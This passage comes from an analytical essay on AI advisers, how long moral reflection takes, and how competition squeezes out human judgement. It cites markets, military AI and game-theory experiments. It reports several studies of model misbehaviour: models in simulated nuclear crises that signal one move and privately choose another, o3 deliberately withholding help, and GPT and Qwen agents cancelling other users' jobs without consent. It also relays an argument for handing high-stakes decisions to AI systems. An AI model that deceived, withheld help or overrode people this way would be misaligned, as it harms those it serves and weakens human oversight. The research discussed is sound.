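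This argument still allows some useful forecasts. If the adviser works out what Alice would conclude after a year of thought, the simulated Alice never hears the answer, so the problem does not arise. An Alice who already trusted her later judgement more than her present judgement could skip the year of thought, though she would still have to decide whether to trust the forecast.

### When to stop

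Carlsmith's essay explains why that decision is difficult. It examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them, such as one who knew all the facts, would value. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept something like this view, but found it hard to say which idealised version should count.

Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and cannot explain the appeal to the present Joe, who would prefer happy puppies playing in the grass. The present Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same enhancement, but he cannot tell whether it would show him something precious or only turn him into a kind of alien.

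The same problem comes up on a smaller scale. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows in advance that it would convert them too could still regard the book as either an insight or brainwashing. The order in which people read books and meet each other could also affect what they end up valuing.

Reflection may also have no natural end. If Carlsmith defined the right answer as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, he could still ask why not a hundred copies or a billion years. Every process could be checked by a longer one. If so, an adviser cannot discover how long reflection takes, because people have to choose when to stop. Torges also calls the length a choice.

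People using AI to reflect might reasonably choose to stop quite early. Carlsmith says he would be strongly inclined to listen to a version of himself that had seen far more of the world but was not much smarter. He becomes less confident as the imagined versions become stranger. A reader of his essay suggested proceeding in small steps, each of which approves the next, and Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to that process. The first few steps would probably be the least controversial, and they might not take long.

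### The case for letting AI systems decide

If people slow reflection down, one answer is to stop relying on them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think hard about moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to respond in a period when some threats may require quicker decisions than any person can make.

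On this view, once AI systems have better judgement than people, having people decide with AI advice would be worse than letting the AI systems decide. Bentham's Bulldog compares it to giving an amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. People would also be most likely to reject the advice they most needed. If AI systems told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously, most would probably ignore it, just as many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

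Bentham's Bulldog compares three possible outcomes. In the best, the right values guide the world. In the second, a compromise between reasonable values does. In the third, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if people stay in charge, no particular set of moral values guides the world. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second outcome has less than a tenth of the value of the best, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second. Someone who accepted these guesses would see little point in a long reflection that left people in control.

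The proposal still takes some time, because even if the AI systems were good, people would need to find that out before handing over power. They should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and won't lock in their current values. The systems should also be far more intelligent than people and have made good lower-stakes decisions, such as in running a company. Bentham's Bulldog does not say how long this would take, and is mainly concerned with whether to hand over power, not when.

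### If there are moral facts, and if there are not

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are correct, working out what to value partly involves learning moral facts, and AI can speed up that learning. Torges accepts that learning would be enough if grasping a moral fact were also overwhelmingly motivating. On other versions of realism, a person could learn the truth and still not care about it.

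Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people wouldn't care, and treats this as a reason to give the decision to AI systems that would. Torges treats the same indifference as a reason why people need time. If an adviser has found the moral truth, Bentham's Bulldog has the stronger case, because until people accept it, they will either act on mistakes or not act at all.

It is less clear why people who don't care about the truth would agree to the handover. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens farther away. People could then take as long as they liked to decide how to live within the solar system. They would also need a way to tell whether the AI systems had found the truth. Bentham's Bulldog proposes testing the systems' skill at philosophy, partly by surveying professional philosophers, and then asking the systems what is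 true. Philosophers disagree about a great deal, so the testing might be slow.

If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog would have AI systems act like a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. In one example, half the seats go to people who want to maximize total welfare. Another 30% go to people who hold a person-affecting view, on which there may be no moral reason to create extra happy people. The last 20% go to people who think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some critical level.

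Carlsmith's problem applies here too, because the number of seats depends on how people reflect, and there is no fact about which way is right. An AI system that chose the procedure would already have made some of the decisions meant for the parliament. Bentham's Bulldog can reply that the compromise only has to be better than what people would do by default. Carlsmith's essay gives this some support, since he thinks that even if his possible idealised selves disagreed about a lot, hardly any of them would want to spend their resources torturing cats. So if there are no moral facts, AI could still quickly rule out many terrible futures, but people might need much longer to choose among the rest.

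Torges also objects to the quick route because Alice's future self, after thousands of years of reflection, might want a world that the present Alice neither understands nor cares about, and the present Alice would have to live in it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will drift a long way over time unless someone locks in today's values, which would be terrible. This is a good answer about the distant future, but it is weaker over a few decades, when people who live through a change can still object to it.

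### Who gets ahead by deferring

Torges expects people to defer to AI systems about facts, partly because selection will favour those who defer quickly. Competition could therefore affect how people reflect even if everyone takes some time to reflect.

Suppose Alice insists on understanding her adviser's plans before she approves them, while Bob approves his at once. They start out the same size, and Bob doubles every year. If checking makes Alice grow a tenth more slowly, she will double only 18 times in 20 years. Bob will then be four times her size, and she will have a fifth of their combined total, even though she never paused and her adviser was as good as his. Others who see this may copy Bob, or Alice may give up checking.

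Deferring to an adviser does little harm when the adviser is right about facts. Alice loses nothing important by accepting an engineering report she has not read. But Bob would also save time by letting his adviser decide what his resources are for, and both kinds of deference speed growth. The pressure to defer on such decisions depends on how often they hold up the work. Bob gains nothing by settling the purpose of a mine early if he can leave it open until the mine is finished, but he gains a lot from a quick decision about what kind of society to found if he can't launch a settlement without one.

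Torges notes that some groups may refuse to defer to AI systems because the systems will discover truths those groups would rather not believe. Groups that refuse would tend to fall behind the groups that do defer, even if they have good reasons to hesitate over a question of values.

Bentham's Bulldog also expects selection pressure to push people towards giving critical decisions to AI, and doubts that people can stay in charge in the long run. But competition may not produce the careful handover that Bentham's Bulldog wants, because the tests and trial period take time and a hurried actor has a reason to skip them. Even if better systems were available, competition could also bring about a future that Bentham's Bulldog worries about, in which AI systems that only maximise profit control most of the world's resources.

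### Ten years, and the time institutions take

Christiano has imagined biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, though he has said this might not be realistic. He expects strong global coordination before anyone colonises space, but doesn't know whether people would pause long enough for biological deliberation to matter. His best guess, though he doesn't think it especially likely, is that people would quickly make agreements that kept them from losing much by being slow, and many would then reach their conclusions over years or decades. Without such an agreement, someone who spent ten years deliberating alone, while a rival with equal starting resources doubled theirs every year, would end up with about 0.1% of the total.

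Groups also have to consult, pass laws and ratify treaties. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea is a useful comparison because it too dealt with who could claim resources that nobody yet owned. The conference that wrote it opened in December 1973 and adopted the text in April 1982. The convention came into force in November 1994, almost 21 years after the conference opened. Much of the later delay came from a dispute over mining the deep seabed.

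AI could have shortened the nine years of negotiation by drafting text and working out what each proposal would mean for each country. It is harder to see how it would have removed most of the next twelve years, when governments were deciding whether they wanted the deal. The convention also required a year's wait after the sixtieth ratification. Two powers could move faster than a conference of more than 150 states. But if Alice's government gives its citizens three months to comment on a plan, it still has to wait three months, even if an AI system can read all the comments in a minute.

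Forethought suggests a way to begin without knowing how long reflection will take. The country leading in AI could pause frontier development for one month, then use better AI advice to decide whether to extend the pause. It could also invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after advanced AI. If a month was too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The Law of the Sea took about 250 times as long, so a temporary text seems much more likely than a final one.

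Short pauses make little difference at first. If Alice and Bob started with equal shares and Alice paused alone for a month while Bob doubled every year, she would still have 49% of the total. After eleven one-month extensions she would have 33%, so she could find it harder to justify each new month just as the questions became more difficult.

The estimates differ mainly in how much of the reflection people do for themselves.

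| Estimate | Where it comes from | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A million years | MacAskill in 2018, quoted by Torges | Humanity is safe and has plenty of time |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill in 2018, interviewed by Wiblin and Harris | Billions of people debate, and nobody settles the stars meanwhile |
| Thousands of years | Forethought | Decision-makers go through the full process themselves |
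| A human life, arguably several generations | Torges | People change their values through their own experience |
| About 21 years | Law of the Sea, 1973 to 1994 | Many states negotiate and ratify without AI |
| Ten years to a generation | Christiano | Biological humans deliberate, if they have the time |
| Months | Forethought | Decision-makers defer to AI advisers |
| Weeks or months | Torges, on what others in the field take seriously | AI systems do almost all the reflecting |
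| However long testing takes | Bentham's Bulldog | People decide only when to hand over, and AI systems go on reflecting |

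## Do faster AI-enabled decisions leave time for judgement?

Alice loses little by thinking for a month if her rival Bob only grows a bit larger in that time. She loses far more if they are competing for things that go to whoever acts first and Bob's AI systems act every hour. So she needs to know both how long reflection takes and how much time her rivals will leave her for it.

### How competition can remove review

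Suppose Alice and Bob both look for useful sites in space, and each site belongs to whoever files a claim first. They take two days to survey a site and eight days to review what it should be used for, so each gets half of the sites. A site is worth 100 after a full review, and each day they cut from the review lowers that by 5, because the owner makes more mistakes. (All these figures are invented.) Competition then works as follows:

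1. Bob cuts his review to seven days. He now gets every site, each worth 95 to him.
2. Alice's eighth day of review has become a liability, because by the time she finishes it the site is gone. She drops it, or hands that part of the review to a faster AI system.
3. They each get half of the sites again, so Bob's advantage has disappeared. The eighth day doesn't come back, though, because if either of them restored it alone, the other would get every site.
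4. Bob cuts another day, and Alice follows.

This continues until neither does any review. Sites are then worth 60 and each party gets half, so each averages 30 per site instead of the original 50.

They keep shortening their reviews because filing slightly earlier wins a much larger share of the sites. If filing a day early raised Bob's share only from 50% to 52%, cutting a day from his review would lower his average to 49.4 per site, so he wouldn't cut it.

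AI can also give people more time to decide. The time left for judgement is the time before it is too late to act, minus the time needed to analyse the situation and carry out the decision. Suppose a rival's missiles will land in 30 minutes, officers need 12 minutes to work out what is happening, and an order takes 5 minutes to carry out. The leader has 13 minutes to decide. If an AI system cuts the analysis to 2 minutes, the leader has 23. But if the rival then builds missiles that arrive in 10 minutes, the leader has only 3.

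AI is likely to leave more time for judgement by speeding up analysis, but also to reduce that time by letting rivals act faster. Which effect is larger may depend on the kind of decision.

### Trading races

Economists have measured such a race most closely in financial markets. If a trading firm offers to sell a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and the price of S&P 500 futures then rises in Chicago, the offer is too cheap. The firm tries to cancel it while other firms try to buy. The exchange handles requests one at a time, in the order they arrive, so somebody profits by being first even if everyone saw the price change at the same moment. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

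Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of the exchanges. Firms have spent money on microwave links, undersea cables and property next to exchanges to gain tiny speed advantages. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to buy speed to avoid losing to faster firms, and investors bear the cost through a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

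Ordinary market data don't include the losers of these races, because a failed request leaves the list of offers unchanged. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's own message records, which do include failures. They had about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. They counted an event as a race if it met four conditions:

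- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- They were all trying to take an offer, or some were trying to take it while others tried to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They acted at practically the same time.

Trading programs raced each other 537 times a day, or about once a minute, to trade the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light, which is at least 20,000 times as long. People therefore cannot exercise judgement during such a race and can only decide beforehand how their programs should behave.

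Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. Their estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how they define a race. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The figures are eleven years old. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) found an average of 68 latency-arbitrage opportunities per share per day in a sample of 120 US shares from 2010 to 2023. It identified them from price movements, so its count isn't comparable with London's. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined data from CME, a large futures exchange in Chicago, where orders often arrive within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation for this timing, but CME's public data leave out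 the failed attempts that could confirm it.

Faster trading also helped investors. Trading became much cheaper as it moved from trading floors to computers, although most of the savings came before firms were competing over microseconds. That later race costs investors only about 5p for every £1,000 traded. Few people would want to deliberate over a £2 trade anyway. Markets are therefore good evidence that competition can push people out of a decision altogether, but weaker evidence that this does much harm.

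### Taking away the reward for speed

Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as if they had arrived together, and match buyers and sellers at a single price.

Suppose one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another, and news is equally likely to arrive at any moment in that tenth of a second. The faster firm's lead matters only if the news arrives so late that its order gets into the auction and its rival's doesn't, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, both orders get in, and firms that want the underpriced fund have to outbid each other. The price rises towards the fund's new value, and the firm that made the old offer loses much less.

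Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing these races would lower investors' cost of trading by 17%. They also point out that the firms profiting from the races have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

A tenth of a second is still too little time for a person to think, but the interval can be set to suit the decision. If Alice and Bob's claims all took effect once a year, regardless of when in the year they were filed, both could go back to reviewing each site for eight days. An exchange can impose such a rule on everyone who trades there, whereas two independent powers would have to agree on it.

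### How long military leaders have

A hasty decision in war can be disastrous. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to launch their missiles before an enemy's arrive, but they may have days or weeks in other nuclear crises.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to AGI would leave leaders less time for judgement because it would speed up the automation of warfare. States might then let AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they will keep people in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and a weaker state that was losing ground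 might find automation attractive.

Rendall and colleagues concede that delegating the decision to AI might make it more rational, but they argue that AI systems short of superintelligence could miss things people grasp intuitively, absorb biases from human data, or be deceived by an adversary. People who didn't recognise these weaknesses might trust the systems too much.

These problems arise from flawed AI. If Alice's adviser is as accurate as we have assumed, she may do better to let it determine whether the missiles on her screen are real. But accurate advice does not remove the pressure to act first. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire even if the fear was unjustified. Alice might learn from her adviser that Bob probably won't attack, but that she will have no time to respond if he does.

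Stefan Torges describes the same pressure in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an October 2026 article for Forethought. Autonomous forces could shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Torges writes that once an adversary has automated its forces, matching it can become "a forced move". Military institutions may resist for a while. The US Air Force, for example, was slow to adopt drones, which threatened its pilots' careers, until wartime demand forced it to expand their use rapidly.

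A person can also stay in the chain of command without having time to judge anything. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand AI targeting recommendations in a day is only rubber-stamping them. In a twelve-hour shift, that would leave 43 seconds for each. The Center contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 had enough time to question a single warning of an American attack and correctly dismissed it as false.

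*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that AI recommendations could lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a person formally remains in control. *When Human in the Loop Isn't the Same as Human Control* argues that fear and haste lead people to rely more on a machine's output when they have the least opportunity to check it.

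Decisions sometimes go unreviewed even when there is time to review them. The US president can order a nuclear first strike without anyone else's approval, even though a first strike doesn't have to be decided in minutes. Torges says that every attempt to require independent approval has failed. Leaders may resist review because it limits their power, in which case more time would not make them accept it.

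Some weapons let a leader act quickly on a warning and decide later whether to attack. Nuclear bombers that took off on warning would return to base unless they received an authenticated order to strike, but a missile cannot be recalled after launch. A leader who can respond with a reversible step gains time to find out whether the warning was true.

A fight between automated forces might leave people no time for judgement. An 80,000 Hours interview with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written two books on AI and war, raises the possibility of a "flash war" that escalates too quickly for people to control. In the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within the hour. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading in Chicago helped to stop the fall, but nobody could impose a similar halt on both sides of a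 war.

### Making the judgement in advance

People may not need time to think during a crisis if they have done their thinking beforehand. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that people control a military AI system mainly when they design it, not when it acts. Even if designers can't foresee every situation, it argues, one person under pressure won't necessarily have better priorities than a system carefully built around military doctrine, rules of engagement and ethical limits.

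This argument is persuasive for decisions that come up often and in familiar forms. Much of war would have to work this way anyway. Torges points out that if a commander orders an autonomous force to take an island, something has to turn that command into orders for individual ships, and the commander can't realistically approve them all. The commander can still think hard about whether to take the island.

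But competition can also shorten the time available for design. If Bob fields a new system every month, Alice's year of testing puts her in the same position as her eight-day review did. A country could protect some time by law. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a "temporal minimum" that would keep semi-autonomous operation as the default and allow full autonomy only as an exception for particular missions. If a country adopted such a rule alone, it would risk being slower than an enemy without one, so it might grant more exceptions in wartime.

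### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since overtaken all three. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

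The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had an explicit deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before time ran out. An accident turned that attack into full nuclear war, as also happened in another of its games. Payne found that only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

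Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline. This suggests that a deadline can make a losing player gamble. But the evidence is limited because there were few games and, as Payne acknowledges, the deadlines were part of the scenarios. Crises with deadlines also had different stories and stakes from open-ended ones, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of those differences.

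The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not how much a model could think before each one. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as were recorded in 43 hours of meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Thinking faster wouldn't have helped a player who was losing on the last turn. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a decision-maker has no time to think, and better evidence about what happens when a chance is about to disappear.

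The models also differed from the good advisers assumed here. They were playing leaders in a contest, and eight of their options involved giving something up, from a minor concession to complete surrender. No model ever chose any of these, even when losing badly. A better adviser might have found a settlement well before the deadline.

### Which decisions about the long-term future are fast?

Competitive pressure puts decisions about the long-term future most at risk when a small lead determines who wins and nobody can reverse the result.

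| Decision | What limits the time available | Time for human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a missile warning | The missiles' flight time | Minutes, plus any planning done in advance |
| Claiming a star, if the first to launch gets it | The rival's next launch | Very little once both are ready to launch |
| Deploying a new military AI system | The rival's next system | Perhaps months, but shrinking if rivals speed up |
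| Signing a treaty | The slowest state whose consent it needs | Months or years |
| Adopting a constitution | The procedure for approving it | Months or years |

A treaty between Alice and Bob has no effect until both accept it, so Alice gains nothing by signing first. Here AI mostly speeds up analysis, which leaves her more of the negotiating period to decide whether she likes the terms. The same is true of a constitution that needs the approval of many groups.

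Such negotiations can still have a deadline if the balance of power is shifting. In an October 2026 article for Forethought, Avi Parrack considers talks over American weapons in space. The United States would gain by stalling, because its position would improve with every launch. Its rivals would need to settle early or bargain later from a much weaker position. They would have more time than a leader facing incoming missiles, but perhaps not enough to discuss everything they wanted to.

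However, states don't always act when an opportunity is closing. Parrack points out that the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union, though the mathematician John von Neumann urged it to. China's nuclear forces were vulnerable to a first strike for more than three decades, and no one attacked them. But in the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war to reverse a sudden change. Parrack concludes that history doesn't show restraint to be the default.

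Fast decisions can also leave people little to decide by the time they finish deliberating. If AI systems have claimed every useful site before Alice and Bob finish their constitution, the constitution can regulate the owners but may not be able to change who owns the sites. This can happen even if no single claim is important enough to review, just as no single £2 trading race is worth anyone's attention.

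Decisions about claiming distant stars would need to be fast only because of the rule for awarding claims. A probe would take years to reach even the nearest star, so a few months of thought before launch would delay its arrival little by comparison.

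## Do equally good advisers help careless actors as much as careful ones?

An AI adviser can help people get what they want (advice about means) and work out what to want (advice about ends). Alice's adviser can tell her which sites in space are easiest to reach, how to build faster probes and what Bob will probably do next. It can also help her decide whether those sites should hold people, digital minds or nothing.

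Bob already has a goal, so he can immediately use advice about how to reach it. Advice about which goals to pursue takes longer to use, because he has to think it over and may change his goal. If Bob is careless, he skips this second kind and keeps gaining power. Alice, who is careful, uses both kinds and loses time on the second. So the same adviser, on the same terms, can add more to Bob's power than to hers.

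The two kinds overlap a little. Bob can't ask which site to claim first without some idea of what the sites are for, and a few hours' thought about ends might save him from spending years on something he doesn't want. But he only needs enough of an answer to keep acting.

### Identical advisers, unequal results

Suppose that without AI Alice and Bob would both double their resources every 20 years, and that Alice would need 20 years to reflect, during which she wouldn't grow. They then get identical advisers, which let each of them double every year. The table shows Alice's position if the adviser also shortens her reflection by various amounts. (All the figures are invented.)

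| | Alice's reflection takes | Bob's doublings meanwhile | Alice's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisers | 20 years | 1 | 33% |
| Identical advisers | 5 years | 5 | 3% |
| Identical advisers | 1 year | 1 | 33% |
| Identical advisers | 1 month | 1/12 | 49% |

If the adviser speeds up reflection and growth by the same factor, giving Alice and Bob equal access doesn't affect their relative power. Bob's lead widens if growth speeds up more and narrows if reflection does. A wider lead seems more likely, unless Alice is willing to defer to her adviser about what goals to pursue.

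Good advice about how to achieve goals can also remove a penalty for haste. Suppose that without advisers, Alice spends a fifth of her time checking her plans, while Bob never checks his and loses a fifth of his growth to mistakes, so they grow at the same rate. An adviser that instantly catches practical mistakes gives Bob that growth back. Alice can stop checking for those mistakes too, but any time she still spends considering which goals to pursue now puts her behind Bob.

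Alice's adviser may also have fewer plans to offer her. Carlsmith points out that agents with good values may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and may have frail biological humans to protect. If Alice won't deceive Bob, her adviser can consider only honest plans, while Bob's can consider any plan. Her honesty may still help her if it makes others more willing to deal with her.

### Would a good adviser slow Bob down?

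But Bob's adviser is supposed to serve Bob, and racing may be bad for him. In the earlier example, the pause lasts five years and resources double every year. If Bob assumes that haste would spoil only 10% of the value of what he wins, he will want to race even if Alice waits. If his adviser convinces him that haste would spoil 60%, he will prefer to wait, provided Alice waits too.

To learn this, Bob needs some advice about ends, which is the kind he skips. But warning him takes much less time than the reflection itself. An adviser could tell Bob that he will probably regret hurrying without having worked out what he would want instead, just as an engineer can tell you that a bridge needs an inspection without knowing what is wrong with it. A good adviser would tell him this even if he hadn't asked, so advice could slow down people who race by mistake.

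A good adviser would not slow Bob down if he understood the race and liked the result. If he cares only about growing, he will use his adviser to grow faster. Carlsmith also suspects that competition favours agents who come to value power or resources for their own sake, so Bob might come to prefer racing even if he started by mistake.

Distrust is harder for an adviser to deal with. If Bob's adviser expects Alice to race, it should usually tell him to race too, and in a prisoner's dilemma it should tell him to race whatever she does. Identical advisers may help a little, because Alice can ask hers what it would recommend to someone in Bob's position. But she doesn't know what Bob has told his adviser about his aims, or whether he will take its advice.

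### How AI models play cooperation games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate less than models that don't. In one of its six games, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them in a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. Everyone ends up with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. But when a player puts in 100 points, their own contribution returns only 50 to them, so in a single round a player always ends up with more by keeping the points.

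OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, its reasoning model, contributed in 20. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 trials and o1 in 16. The gap between Google's models was even larger. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, cooperating in 100 trials of the prisoner's dilemma without extended reasoning and 96 with it.

Li and Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University also had groups of four play the pot game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and taking a share of everyone else's. Similarly, if Bob raced while his neighbours waited, he would get ahead of them but leave the group worse off.

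Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later work suggests that reasoning isn't the main cause. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four single-round games, with instructions to maximise their own points. The newer models nearly always refused to cooperate, whether or not they reasoned first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including repeated ones. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size or whether it could reason.

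A cooperative player isn't always a good adviser. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most of the earlier rounds but never in the last. If Bob wants only points, defecting in the last round, as Gemini did, is the better advice. A low cooperation rate may just mean that a model is doing what a selfish client would want.

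Reasoning models can also cooperate more when it is worthwhile. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the average cooperation score of three such models was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found a less defensible kind of refusal, in which models deliberately withheld help they could have given at no disadvantage to themselves. In the private reasoning the researchers analysed, OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times. An adviser that behaved this way would serve even Bob badly.

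In all these experiments the models played for themselves, rather than advising a person who then had to decide whether to follow the advice.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Separate agents can do badly even when nobody is trying to win. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of simulated users something to share, such as a computing budget. The users' requests competed but left room for sensible compromises. Either a single agent served every user, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The researchers ran 77 scenarios with up to five models, usually 20 times per scenario.

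The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

| What the users shared | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

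In the fourth setting, users shared a food order or a travel booking, and one made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

Much of the gap was due to disorganization. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the food and travel setting, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. Simple rules helped a lot. At the clinic, three instructions about booking promptly and acting on information from other callers raised the separate Opus 5 agents' score to 95%, above the single agent's.

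GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, so a scrupulous agent could hold its group back.

The experiment bears only indirectly on Alice and Bob, because its agents acted for their users instead of advising them, and its main scores measure how the group did, not whether a careless user beat a careful one. AI models judged which interference lacked consent, and the researchers did not check those judgements against people's. The experiment does show that giving everyone a capable agent isn't enough to get them a good joint result.

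Identical advisers can also send everyone to the same place. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents the same information and counted how many of eight jobs they completed. With the model Sol, groups completed 6 on average. When each agent also received a different number, they completed 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, they completed only 5.1. If Alice's and Bob's advisers both pick the same star as the best, they will fight over it while other stars stay empty.

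### When advice or mediation made people cooperate

Advice can restrain competitors even when each of them gets it privately. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) put 129 people into groups of three to play rival firms for 25 rounds. The more the firms produced in total, the lower the price. Each firm would earn about 613 a round if all three produced the competitive amount, and about 817 if all three held back to the level that was best for them jointly. But if only two held back, the third could earn 1,089 by producing more.

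The researchers gave some participants advice biased towards producing less, without telling them about the bias. These participants produced less and earned more than they would have by competing fully. Consumers would have paid for this through higher prices, so a pause that suits the competitors isn't always good for everybody else. The advice worked by recommending less production than the most profitable response to rivals' latest moves. An adviser devoted to one client might not recommend that, unless it expected the rivals to hold back too.

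People can also ignore advice that would help the group. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Depending on the game, they could use an AI system as an adviser, a coach that commented on their plans, or a delegate that acted for them. In an earlier study, groups with no AI had achieved 54% of the maximum possible gains. Access to an adviser added less than one percentage point. Access to a delegate added about eight, though this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10).

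The same AI model powered all three. Players with an adviser often changed its proposals or ignored them, and waiting for its reply took about a sixth of each turn. Even so, 44% said they would choose the adviser if they played again, while 19% would choose the delegate. If delegation works better, Bob may gain by delegating decisions while Alice insists on weighing each one. But every good trade in this game benefits both sides, which isn't true of a race for stars.

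The largest gains came from systems that worked on the whole group. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an AI planner to recommend which group members should form or break links. Cooperation ended at 77.7% in groups with the planner and 42.8% in groups whose links stayed fixed. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, also got people to sustain a common resource by having an AI planner allocate it. Planners like these serve everyone in the group at once, and someone has to put them in charge.

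Tewolde and colleagues tested arrangements that selfish players could join voluntarily. On a scale from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 100 (everybody does), their models scored about 7 without these arrangements. They scored 70 when each player could hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everyone could read in advance, and 80 when players could sign contracts to pay each other for particular choices. When the researchers then simulated users switching to the models that earned most, the scores rose to nearly 100. So clever, selfish advisers need not lead to a race if their clients have some way to make binding commitments.

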